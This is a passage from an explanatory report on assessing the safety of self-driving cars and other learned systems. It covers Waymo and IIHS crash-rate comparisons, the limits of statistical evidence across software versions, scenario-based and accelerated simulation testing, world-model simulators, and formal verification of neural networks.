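| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 80 | about 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
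| Pedestrian injured | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | about 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

These differences are too large to be due to chance, but a biased benchmark could explain part of them. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates people never report to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about three quarters. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes the comparison less favourable to its cars. It cannot adjust for the time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. Crash rates are higher at night, so the comparison understates the cars' safety if they drive more at night than people do, and overstates it if they drive less.

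Newer safety equipment could also explain some of the difference. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re looked at this using insurance claims from 25 million miles. Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven vehicles in general, and 90 per cent fewer than human-driven vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021. Vehicle age therefore accounts for little of the difference, although Waymo took part in this study as well.

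The figures for single cities are weaker evidence. Waymo reports no serious-injury crashes in Austin or Atlanta. Over the 21 million miles Waymo has driven in Austin, human drivers would be expected to have between three and four such crashes, with about a 3 per cent chance of having none. In Atlanta they would be expected to have about two, with about a 15 per cent chance of having none. A regulator who applied the Gain & Guard Rule to each city could not yet tell from serious injuries whether Waymo met the Guard condition in Atlanta.

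### An independent check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit funded by US car insurers, published its own comparison in July 2026. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places and years. The data cover about 50 million driverless miles and 222 billion human miles between 2021 and 2024.

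The IIHS researchers chose a broader outcome than Waymo, which made human and company crash reports harder to compare. A person who scrapes a bumper often tells nobody, whereas NHTSA at that time required companies to report even a car scraping its underside on a kerb ramp. The researchers removed duplicate reports and incidents that were not real crashes on public roads, then judged whether an ordinary person would have reported each remaining crash to the police. They counted a crash in which an airbag deployed, but not one in which somebody complained of pain and then left the scene. Of 736 crashes involving several companies, 22 per cent qualified, and 64 of these involved a Waymo car with no human driver.

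Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement*. Allowing for chance variation in a count of 64 crashes, the reduction would be between about 60 and 76 per cent. This range doesn't include uncertainty from the researchers' judgements about which crashes to exclude. But at the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had about 203 reportable crashes, so the researchers would need to have wrongly excluded more than two thirds of that number to reverse the result.

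IIHS had to rely on Waymo's mileage figures, so the two comparisons share a possible source of error. However, Waymo would have had to overstate its mileage threefold to produce the whole difference. IIHS also found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure. Waymo's rate of reportable crashes varied by city. It was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the cars had driven relatively little.

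IIHS could not repeat the exercise for any other company because US rules do not require companies to publish how far their cars drive, and only Waymo does so voluntarily. IIHS identified 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles and 10 involving Zoox vehicles, but ten crashes would be a poor record over 1 million miles and an excellent one over 100 million. IIHS President David Harkey said that the current data collection system "isn’t good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

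### Deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes, because it has not driven far enough for a statistically meaningful result. Its 271.3 million miles are almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's first calculation. If none of the three crashes in the most serious category was fatal, the record would roughly support the claim that Waymo's death rate is no higher than the national rate in 2013. If all three were fatal, the 95 per cent upper limit on Waymo's rate would be about 2.9 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, well above the 2013 national rate.

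Even the favourable case would be a rough comparison, because the national figure includes motorways, rural roads and motorcycles. The large reduction in serious injuries is a good reason to expect fewer deaths, provided that fatal crashes have similar causes to those that injure people. A rare fault that caused few but very severe crashes would make that assumption false.

### New software and new cities

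Waymo's 271.3 million miles were driven with many versions of its software. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires the test miles behind a reliability claim to come from the same version of the software. This requirement is especially important for learned components. A programmer who changes one rule can often show which functions the change affects, but retraining a network adjusts many weights at once, so its developer cannot.

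Suppose a fleet drives 20 million miles a month and receives new software every month. A month without a death shows only that the current version's death rate is below 15 per 100 million miles (from *n* ≈ 3/*r*), which is about 14 times the US rate. The next version then replaces it, and the count of miles starts again at zero.

Waymo pools miles across versions because dividing them would leave too few for each one, and it points out that researchers do the same when they study automatic emergency braking from several manufacturers. Pooling is a reasonable way to find out whether the service has prevented injuries so far, but it provides much less evidence about the newest version. Waymo decides whether each version is ready through a separate approval process before release.

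Developers can look for a trend across versions by counting more frequent events. Zhao and colleagues did this with 528 disengagements, in which control passed from the software to a human driver, from 51 months of Waymo test data. They estimated that the median distance to the next disengagement was 7,000 to 8,000 miles. They warn against treating disengagements as a measure of safety, partly because a company could then reduce takeovers without reducing the danger. If the latest update has made the car worse, the trend will not show it until the car fails again.

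An assessor who reuses old evidence for a changed system needs grounds for believing that the change did no harm. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) makes this assumption explicit in a conservative Bayesian method, using the example of a car that drives in one city through autumn and winter, then through spring and summer. If the new conditions are no worse for safety than the old ones, the earlier miles reduce how much new driving the assessor needs. But the doubts add up, so an assessor who is 95 per cent confident in the old system and 90 per cent confident that the new one is no worse can be sure of only 85 per cent confidence in the new one.

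A driving record is weaker evidence of safety in a new city. Waymo says that none of the cities in its comparison has appreciable snowfall, but in July 2026 it announced that it would soon begin driving without a human specialist in Denver, where winters are snowy. The existing record is evidence that Waymo can build a safe service, but it contains almost no direct evidence about driving on snow.

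A cautious developer can begin with a few cars and add more as clean miles accumulate. This practice is called confidence bootstrapping. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes earlier work by Bishop and colleagues that gives it a mathematical basis. Littlewood and Strigini's formula shows why it can work. After 10 million clean miles, the chance of another 10 million is only 50 per cent, but the chance of another million is about 91 per cent. The developer makes a claim only about the near future, and exposes few people to the risk while there is little evidence.

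### School buses in Austin

Drivers in Texas must stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop sign extended, because children may be crossing the road. In November 2025, the Austin school district told Waymo that the district had recorded 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses since the start of the school year. In one case, a pupil who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Waymo had already changed its software to fix the fault, but the district counted at least five cases afterwards. Waymo issued a software recall in December. More violations followed, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, opened an inquiry.

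None of the 19 cases involved a collision, so they don't count towards a crash rate. Waymo's figures for Austin up to June 2026, which cover that school year, put injury crashes 84 per cent below the human benchmark. Cars rarely meet stopped school buses, and most illegal passes do no harm, so a serious fault in this situation can persist for a long time before it affects the crash rate. Crash rates also omit most of the disruption robotaxis cause when they stop in traffic and block emergency vehicles.

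To measure the fault, an assessor also needs to know how many encounters produced the violations and what kind of error occurred each time. Nineteen failures in 100 encounters with stopped buses would mean that the cars had hardly learned the rule, while 19 in 10,000 would suggest an unusual combination of circumstances. Salako and Muhammad discuss a safety monitor that makes 50,000 decisions and gets four wrong. If the log does not record the type of error, the monitor may have braked four times for no reason or missed four real dangers. The researchers found that assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions from such a log even when they try to interpret it cautiously.

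A useful log for school buses would record, for each software version, every bus the cars encountered, whether its stop sign was out, and whether the car stopped. The formula for clean miles could then be applied to these encounters. About 300 in a row without a violation would show with 95 per cent confidence that a new version fails in fewer than one encounter in a hundred.

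## Searching for failures in scenarios and simulation

A fleet may take months to encounter 300 stopped school buses. In a simulator, a developer can run that many encounters in an afternoon and concentrate on the cases most likely to go wrong. The value of the results depends on how the developer picks the cases and how closely the simulator matches real roads.

### From a scenario to a score

A scenario is a short traffic situation that engineers describe with a few numbers. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) examine a cut-in, in which another car changes lanes into the gap ahead of the car under test. The initial gap between the cars and the difference in their speeds define each test. The researchers extracted 11,701 cut-ins from recorded traffic to learn how often each combination occurs.

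The simulator then runs the driving software in closed loop, meaning the car's actions change what it senses next. If the car brakes late, the other car is closer in the next instant, and the software has to respond to that. A recorded drive cannot test this, because the recording follows the human driver's path whatever the software outputs. Small errors that would build up on a real road therefore go unnoticed. *ZYT-World* (2026), which describes a simulator for driving software, gives this weakness as a reason for testing in closed loop.

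After each run, the simulator computes a score for how close the car came to harm, such as the smallest distance between the two vehicles. Suppose the car is travelling 10 metres per second faster than the one cutting in, takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. The gap shrinks by 12.1 metres before the speeds match. The smallest distance is therefore 7.9 metres if the gap starts at 20 metres, and 2.9 metres if it starts at 15. A search algorithm would try shorter gaps next and find a collision at 12 metres.

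The score is useful here because scenarios that produce near misses are similar to those that produce collisions. With a learned detector, this can stop being true. If the detector misses a pedestrian only when her coat matches the wall behind her, the car may stop comfortably for every other coat, and the scores can't guide the algorithm towards the failure. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), an analysis of testing methods, concludes that searches guided by substitute measures of danger are not accurate enough to reproduce failure situations.

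### Checking a fixed catalogue

The simplest use of scenarios resembles a driving test. Liu and colleagues chose 14 scenarios covering the kinds of situation behind 71.5 per cent of crashes in their urban domain. They graded each scenario's cases by how hard the car would have to brake, compared with human drivers in recorded traffic. A high-risk cut-in requires harder braking than 99 per cent of those drivers used. Each case runs three times, and the car fails if it collides even once in any scenario.

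The researchers ran this test in simulation on Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving package. The software failed, passing six of the 14 scenarios according to the abstract and eight according to the main text.

Passing would have shown basic competence in those situations, but not a crash rate, because the researchers picked cases to cover a range of difficulty, while most situations in traffic are easy. Developers can also prepare for the specific cases in a fixed catalogue. A car that drives past stopped school buses can still pass the test if the catalogue doesn't include one.

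### Hunting for failures

Falsification is a search for any case in which the system breaks a stated safety requirement. In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) distinguish falsification from searching for the most likely failure and from estimating the probability of failure. A single counterexample shows that a requirement does not always hold. An unsuccessful search is much weaker evidence that it does, because only a proof covering all inputs could rule out failures.

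The easiest failures to find are often implausible, such as a crash that requires every sensor to be wrong at once. Adaptive stress testing searches for more likely failures. A learning algorithm adds a disturbance at each moment of a simulated drive, such as an error in the measured position of another vehicle. It receives a higher reward for more probable disturbances and a penalty if the drive ends without a collision. Over many runs, it learns which sequences of fairly ordinary errors cause a crash.

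Researchers had previously tested such methods almost entirely on simple academic driving software. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applies them to the planner of a commercial self-driving truck. In the test scenario, a vehicle cuts in front of the truck while noise distorts the truck's estimate of its position. Random sampling produced no collisions in 2,000 runs. After 1,000 training runs, adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6 per cent of 300 further runs. A second method repeatedly trains a generative model on the noise sequences that brought the vehicles closest together. After the same amount of training, it caused nine collisions in 300 runs.

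The 94.6 per cent measures the success of the search, not the danger of the truck. Stress testing found noise sequences that followed a similar pattern and were far less probable, under the researchers' noise model, than those from the generative model. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) describes this tendency to converge on a single failure as a general drawback of falsification. The generative model produced only nine collisions, but they were more informative. In four of them, the truck's brakes could not have prevented the crash, while the other five pointed to faults in the planner that engineers could fix.

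Warner and colleagues assumed the sensor noise rather than measuring it on a real sensor. They set the typical error along the road at 1 metre plus 2 per cent of the distance, which is 2 metres for a vehicle 50 metres away, and treated this as the worst that an acceptable sensor would produce. The noise shifts the vehicle's position but never removes it from the truck's list of objects, and each error is independent of the one before. The search therefore could not have produced a mistake such as a detector losing a pedestrian in a dark coat for three seconds.

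### Estimating how often failures happen

To estimate a failure probability, an assessor has to take account of how often each scenario occurs in traffic. Plain sampling does this by drawing scenarios at their natural frequency and dividing the number of failures by the number of runs. If the failure probability is *f* per scenario, the relative error after *N* runs is about:

1 / √(*fN*)

An error of 10 per cent requires *fN* to be 100. For *f* = 10⁻⁶, that means 10⁸ runs, of which about 100 would fail.

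Importance sampling draws dangerous scenarios more often than they occur and then corrects for having done so. If a scenario *x* has probability *p*(*x*) in traffic and *q*(*x*) in the test, each failure counts with a weight of *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*):

Estimated failure probability = (sum of the weights of the failed runs) / *N*

Suppose one test run in ten ends in failure, and each failure has a weight of 10⁻⁵. The estimate converges to 0.1 × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁶, the correct value. Its relative error after *N* runs is √(0.9 / (0.1*N*)), or 3/√*N*, so 900 runs give the same 10 per cent error as 100 million runs of plain sampling.

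Now suppose that all these failures are cut-ins, and that the car also hits pedestrians in dark clothing at dusk, with a probability of 9 × 10⁻⁶ per scenario. The true failure probability is then 10⁻⁵. If the test never includes such a pedestrian, 900 runs will still give an estimate of 10⁻⁶ with an apparent error of 10 per cent. The estimate is ten times too low, and no one could tell this from the data. Nine million runs would reduce the apparent error to 0.1 per cent, but the estimate would still be ten times too low.

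Corso and colleagues state that *q*(*x*) must be above zero for every failure that can occur, a rule this test breaks. Obeying the rule is not enough in practice. If the test draws the dusk failures once in a billion runs, each of those failures has a weight of 9,000. A batch of 900 runs will almost certainly contain none of them, and the estimate will be too low, as before. If one turns up, the estimated probability will be about 10, although no probability can exceed 1.

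One remedy is to draw some of the runs from ordinary traffic, which limits the weights but is unlikely to find the pedestrian. If 90 of the 900 runs were drawn this way, the chance that any contained a dusk failure would be less than one in a thousand.

### What accelerated testing has achieved

In 2023, Feng, Sun and colleagues extended importance sampling to whole traffic scenes in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. They trained a neural network to control simulated cars that drive normally most of the time and make a dangerous manoeuvre at selected moments. Most moments in traffic are harmless and the network can learn little from them, so the researchers left them out of training, which removed 99.3 per cent of the time steps in one experiment.

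On a simulated two-lane motorway, the trained traffic reduced the number of tests needed from 190 million to about 91,000, a speed-up of roughly 2,100 times. The researchers checked the result by running 234 million tests in ordinary simulated traffic, and the crash rates agreed. They then put a real car among virtual vehicles on two test tracks, where 156 tests on one and 117 on the other were enough to estimate its crash rate to within 30 per cent. They estimated the speed-up there at around 100,000 times, but the figure for ordinary testing was calculated rather than measured, because nobody could run more than 20 million tests on a track.

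Importance sampling can easily go wrong, as a variant of the method shows. When the network learned from traffic it was controlling, it caused more and more crashes in training, yet the resulting test underestimated the car's crash rate. The researchers could tell because they had results from ordinary simulation for comparison. An assessor who used the method because ordinary simulation was too slow could not make that comparison.

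Feng and colleagues varied the road layout and the movements of other vehicles, but not weather or lighting, so their test could not have found a detector that fails at dusk. Liu and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, later applied accelerated testing to whole urban trips. They estimated that Autoware.Universe crashes 3.01 times per thousand miles, about a thousand times the human rate they used for comparison. They also found that the software stopped unexpectedly in certain roundabouts, a fault its developers then fixed.

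Autoware.Universe crashed once every 330 miles, so it did not really need an accelerated test. Plain simulation would have measured its crash rate to within 10 per cent in about 33,000 miles. The commercial truck planner did need an accelerated test, but Warner and colleagues tested it in one kind of manoeuvre with assumed noise and did not estimate how often it would crash in service. Neither study gives a verified crash rate for a commercial system that rarely fails.

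### Scenarios nobody has listed

ISO 21448, the standard on functional insufficiencies, sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether the system handles them safely.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Engineers have identified the scenario and the car handles it. | Engineers have identified the scenario and know that it can lead to harm. |
| **Unknown** | The car would handle the scenario, but nobody has identified it. | The car would cause harm, and nobody has identified the scenario. |

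Developers try to shrink both unsafe areas until the remaining risk is acceptable. They can address a known unsafe scenario by improving the car or excluding the scenario from the operational design domain. They must first discover an unknown one, as happened with the roundabouts. Liu and colleagues use their fixed catalogue for known scenarios and their simulated trips to look for unknown unsafe ones.

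Coverage of a known set is easy to define but hard to achieve. Ten parameters with ten values each give 10 billion combinations, which would take 317 years to run at one per second. Corso and colleagues describe measures that don't require running every combination, such as the size of the largest gap between tested points. But all these measures apply only to the space that engineers defined. If the engineers didn't include clothing as a parameter, the tests could cover the whole space without including anyone in a dark coat.

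Developers cannot calculate coverage of the unknown area, meaning the share of unknown scenarios that testing has found, because nobody can count the ones it has missed. Rueß and Burton (2022) therefore say in *Safe AI* that it is unclear how developers could tell when they have collected enough scenarios. Statisticians can make an indirect estimate from how often new kinds of scenario still appear. If 100,000 recorded encounters include 20 kinds that occurred only once, the chance that the next encounter will be of a new kind is roughly 20 in 100,000. This estimate does not measure how dangerous the new kinds are, and it changes with how finely engineers divide scenarios into kinds.

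The estimate also assumes that future encounters will resemble past ones. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) questions the same assumption in models of failure rates.

### Driving through generated video

A simulator that gives the planner a ready-made list of objects cannot test the learned detector. The detector needs images that change as the car moves. Developers can reconstruct a recorded street in three dimensions and render it from new positions, but the images get worse when the car moves far from the recorded route.

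Since 2025, several developers have turned to world models, which are neural networks that generate the next camera images from earlier images and the car's latest action. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a system in which a driving model chooses a movement and conventional software updates the positions of the car and other road users. The world model turns this layout into video and returns it to the driving model for the next decision. NVIDIA trained the world model on about 21,000 hours of driving. A text description can change the weather or time of day in the video. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports that Xiaomi tests its driving software in a similar loop.

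Waymo (2026) describes a simulator built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive environments. The simulator produces lidar readings as well as images, and the example scenes include a tornado, a flooded street and an elephant. Waymo expects the simulations to help it expand into more markets, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026).

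These simulators are well suited to finding failures but much less suited to estimating their probabilities, because importance sampling depends on how often each scenario occurs in traffic, and nobody knows that for a scenario generated from a text prompt about an elephant. Failures found in generated video also need checking. *HelloWorld* (2026) points out that the driving model bases its decisions on generated images while the world model builds on its own earlier output, so both gradually drift away from the recorded data. If the car then hits a pedestrian, the driving model may have made a mistake, or the world model may have made the pedestrian jump forward, and a search algorithm that looks for collisions will find both kinds.

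### Testing the simulator

Engineers can check a conventional simulator piece by piece. They compare simulated braking distances and sensor readings with measured ones, then run the same scenario in simulation and on a test track and compare the outcomes. They also state the conditions in which the simulated and real results agree.

For a learned detector, the comparison between simulation and reality has to include the detector's mistakes. An engineer can recreate a recorded drive in the simulator and run the detector on both versions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the detector misses a pedestrian in 30 of 1,000 real images and in 30 of the 1,000 matching simulated images, but only 5 pedestrians are missed in both versions. The miss rates are identical, but the simulator is a poor guide to which pedestrians the car will fail to detect. In a related approach, *Drive&Gen* (2025) uses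 a driving planner to measure how realistic generated video is.

A simulated scene that never happened can't be checked against a recording. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes a series of requirements that a world model should meet before its results count as safety evidence. Its video must look plausible and respond to the car's actions. Its developers must state under what conditions and for how long that response is accurate, and the world model must not give results outside those limits. The developers must also be able to tell the world model's errors from the driving model's, and must show that success in simulation predicts success on the road.

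The researchers tested two openly available world models, Vista from 2024 and Epona from 2025, against the early requirements. They commanded 400 manoeuvres and used a separate network to work out from the video how the simulated car had moved.

| Measure | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| Difference from real video (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| Commanded manoeuvre carried out | 33% | 54% |
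| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Time before the average error exceeds half a lane | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista's video looked slightly more realistic, but Epona followed commands much better, so visual quality is an unreliable guide to whether a world model responds correctly. Both models did badly when the car had to start or stop. A car braking at 7 metres per second squared from 30 miles an hour takes 1.9 seconds to stop, and by then Vista's average error is more than half a lane. Two research models are a small sample, and newer ones may do better. Waymo's announcement includes no figures for how closely its simulations match real drives.

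Oefinger and colleagues' results measure how the simulated car moves, not whether a detector would miss the same pedestrians in generated video as on a real street. An assessor would need to know that before using generated video to test the car at dusk. Waymo can make this kind of comparison for snow by recording real drives in Denver and recreating them, but it has no real lidar recording of an elephant on the road to compare with the generated one.

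Simulations of rare failures are hard to validate, even on familiar streets. If a car fails once in a million scenarios, a comparison of 10,000 real scenarios with their simulated copies will probably contain no real failure. Engineers can check that the simulator reproduces hard braking and near misses, which are more common. But they still need a reason to believe that it simulates collisions as accurately, and running more simulations cannot provide one.

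## Mathematical proof about neural networks and the machines they control

A simulation shows what a network does with one input at a time. A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many inputs at once, including ones that no test will ever try. The statement to prove has this form:

For every input *x* in a set *X*, the output *N*(*x*) lies in an allowed set *Y*

Here *N* is the trained network with its weights fixed, and engineers choose *X* and *Y*. For a network that controls braking, *X* might contain every combination of speed and distance at which the car must stop, and *Y* every output that requests full braking. A program called a verifier then tries to prove the statement. It can succeed, find a counterexample or run out of time.

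### A proof about two neurons

Many networks use a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. A very small network might have one input and two ReLU neurons:

*y* = ReLU(2*x*) − ReLU(*x*), for *x* between −1 and 1

Suppose the claim is that *y* is never negative. A person can see that this is true, because both terms are zero when *x* is negative, and *y* = 2*x* − *x* = *x* when *x* is positive. Nobody can do this by eye for thousands of neurons, so a verifier uses bound propagation, which calculates limits on each neuron's output and carries them forward through the network.

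The simplest limits are intervals. The first term lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so *y* lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. These limits are correct but too loose to prove the claim. For *y* to equal −1, *x* would have to be at most 0 in the first term and 1 in the second. This is impossible because both terms share the same *x*, but the intervals don't include that constraint.

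Better verifiers use straight lines as limits. Over this range, ReLU(2*x*) is never below *x*/2, and ReLU(*x*) is never above (*x* + 1)/2. Subtracting the second line from the first shows that *y* is at least −1/2, a tighter limit but still not tight enough.

The verifier can then split the range at *x* = 0. In the lower half, both neurons output zero, so *y* = 0. In the upper half, they output 2*x* and *x*. Plain intervals would again give −1 to 2 for *y*, but the straight-line form gives *y* = 2*x* − *x* = *x*, which is never negative there. The claim holds in both halves, so the proof is complete.

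Branch and bound repeats this procedure, discarding every piece the verifier can prove and splitting the others again. Each split can settle whether one neuron is in its flat part or its sloping part, so a network with 300 unsettled neurons could require 2³⁰⁰ pieces, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verifiers usually need far fewer, because many neurons stay in one part throughout *X* and good bounds settle large pieces early.

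No known verification method avoids exponential growth in running time for every network. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe test networks that encode 3-SAT, a type of logic puzzle. A verifier that was fast on every network would also solve every such puzzle quickly, which no known algorithm can do.

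### Advice for avoiding collisions

The best-known early proofs concern ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its developers first stored the advice in a lookup table of about two gigabytes, then trained 45 small networks to reproduce it in a few megabytes. Each network has 300 neurons, five inputs that describe the two aircraft's relative position and motion, and five outputs, one for each possible piece of advice. Engineers can write requirements for the networks as inequalities. For example, if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network must not output "no conflict".

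In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a verifier that they tested on these networks. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving linear inequalities. Reluplex lets neurons break the ReLU rule temporarily while it searches for a solution and splits only the neurons that it repeatedly fails to repair.

The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Ladner and colleagues report that in the 2026 competition, three verifiers settled all 186 checks with a limit of about two minutes per check. The requirement held in 139 cases, and the verifiers found counterexamples in the other 47.

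### What verifiers could prove in 2026

The competition, VNN-COMP, takes place every year. Eight teams entered in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025), and eleven entered in 2026. The winner in 2026, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 checks in the main track (94 per cent), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The table shows its results on some of the benchmarks.

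| Network | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Camera-based aircraft taxiing | 203,000 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Indoor object recognition from a moving camera | 0.5–7.4 million | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| VGG-16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | about 70,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

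The 94 per cent figure depends heavily on the choice of problems. Almost a third of the checks concern small sentence classifiers, and α,β-CROWN settled all of them. A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to check. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, contain more complicated functions than ReLU, and α,β-CROWN left 77 of 200 checks on very small transformers unsettled.

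A verifier is sound if it never reports a proof of something false. The competition's organisers deduct 150 points for an incorrect result and award 10 for a correct one. They penalised α,β-CROWN once and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, 94 times. These penalties cover missing counterexamples as well as wrong answers, so they are not a count of each program's false proofs. Another entry, SobolBox, is unsound by design because it can report that a requirement holds when an optimised search of sample inputs finds no violation.

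Some false proofs could go unnoticed. A verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 checks in a transformer benchmark, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. The benchmark's creators had removed most cases with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may not expose verifiers that report false proofs. ACT received ten penalties on other problems and did not enter the benchmark that contains hidden counterexamples to catch such errors. Its perfect score is therefore weak evidence that the networks' answers are robust in all 200 cases.

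The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 checks without a penalty. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. An assessor who relied on any of these programs would have to trust its code, and the organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. Many verifiers also treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round numbers, so a requirement that holds by a tiny margin in the proof might fail on the car's processor.

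### From the network to the machine

The ACAS Xu proofs cover one piece of advice at a time. They do not show that two aircraft will avoid a collision, which also depends on how the aircraft respond and on the network's later outputs. Reachability analysis addresses this by following a set of possible states through the closed loop of network and machine. At each step, it calculates every command the network might output from the current set, then every state the machine might reach. If none of these sets includes a collision, the machine will not collide during the period analysed, provided the model of its motion is correct.

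The sets are usually too large, because calculating them exactly is slow or impossible. The extra size can grow quickly. Suppose that a car is up to 1 metre from the centre of its lane on either side, and that its network corrects half of the error at each step:

New position = *x* − *x*/2

After five steps, the car is actually within 3 centimetres of the centre. But plain intervals allow *x* to be 1 metre while the correction is half a metre in the wrong direction, so the calculated limit rises to 1.5 metres after one step and 7.6 metres after five. The analysis therefore cannot rule out a collision in the next lane.

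Splitting the starting range into eight pieces would reduce the limit after five steps to about 1 metre. But a car also has a speed, a heading and a distance to the vehicle ahead. Splitting the range of each of the four quantities into eight would produce 4,096 pieces.

Straight-line forms work better because they preserve the relation between position and correction. A real network does not follow one straight line, so the analysis has to add a margin at each step. Suppose the margin is 10 centimetres. If the car halves every error at each step, the older margins shrink and the total never exceeds 20 centimetres. If the errors persist unchanged, the total reaches 1 metre after ten steps. If the car amplifies them, the total grows exponentially.

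Another approach, which Rueß and Burton describe for emergency braking, is to find a set *S* of safe states such that braking from any state in *S* leaves the car in *S*. A proof about one step then covers any number of steps, so engineers do not need to follow the machine over time. The competition included 12 checks of this kind, for control tasks with two to six state variables, and the best verifiers proved six and refuted six.

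Both approaches need a mathematical model of the machine. In another of the competition's benchmarks, researchers trained a small network to imitate a drone's motion, and verifiers then checked whether the drone's controller would stabilise it. The 68 resulting proofs apply to this model of the drone, and someone still has to establish how closely the real drone matches it.

### Steering by camera

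A camera-based controller is much harder to analyse, because the analysis needs a formula for the image the camera would record from each position, and no such formula exists for a real airfield. In 2021, Sydney Katz and colleagues used a generative network in place of such a formula for an aircraft that steers by camera while taxiing. The generator produces an image from the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers that vary the appearance of the scene. Joining the generator to the controller produces a single network with four inputs instead of one for every pixel.

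Katz and colleagues proved that the controller would keep the aircraft on the runway and guide it towards the centre for every image that the generator could produce. In the competition's taxiing benchmark, which uses the same network, verifiers check whether the steering output stays within a stated margin of a simple linear formula. Where it does, engineers can analyse the aircraft's motion using the formula and the margin instead of the network. Several verifiers proved this for 59 of 60 regions and found a counterexample in the remaining one.

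These are real proofs about a controller that uses images, but two numbers cannot represent every shadow, puddle and tyre mark on a runway. The proofs do not cover camera images that the generator cannot produce. Whether the generator covers enough real images is a statistical question, much like whether a simulator is realistic enough.

### No formula for a pedestrian

For ACAS Xu, engineers can write *X* as a range of distances, angles and speeds. For a pedestrian detector, *X* would have to be the set of all images that contain a pedestrian. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, define a network's error as:

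Error = the sum, over every input *x* for which *N*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*), of the probability of *x*

The function *f* gives the right answer for every input, but nobody can write it down for a pedestrian detector. This problem, called the specification gap, remains no matter how fast verifiers become.

Researchers therefore usually prove a more modest property called local robustness. They take an image that a person has already labelled and try to show that small changes to its pixels cannot change the network's answer:

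*N*(*x*′) = *N*(*x*) whenever no pixel value in *x*′ differs from *x* by more than ε

Pixel values here run from 0 to 1, and a typical ε is between 1/255 and 8/255. Ladner and colleagues include results for networks trained to be easier to verify, using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. With ε at 2/255, one network classified 83.5 per cent of the test images correctly, and a verifier could prove its answer correct and robust for 66.0 per cent. Training for larger changes, with ε at 8/255, lowered these figures to 57.2 and 35.5 per cent.

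Other benchmarks are closer to what a car or robot needs, but they are also limited. One uses a reduced version of the object detector YOLO, with images of 52 by 52 pixels. In 66 of 72 checks, α,β-CROWN proved that at least one detection of the object would remain after any permitted change. In the benchmark for indoor object recognition, the camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance a car at 30 miles an hour covers in less than a microsecond.

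Local robustness can rule out some failures caused by slight sensor noise. It gives no assurance about a pedestrian in a dark coat who looks unlike anyone in the labelled images. A network can also be locally robust while missing a pedestrian in the original image and in every slightly altered copy.

Bensalem and colleagues conclude that existing methods cannot provide the guarantees that safety-critical machines need, and recommend statistical guarantees instead. One of their reasons is that verifiers are unlikely to work on large modern networks. The 18 proofs for VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters, suggest that size alone is less of an obstacle than they thought. Their argument that specifications are missing is stronger, because those 18 proofs are also about changes to the pixels of particular photographs.

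### Stickers on a stop sign

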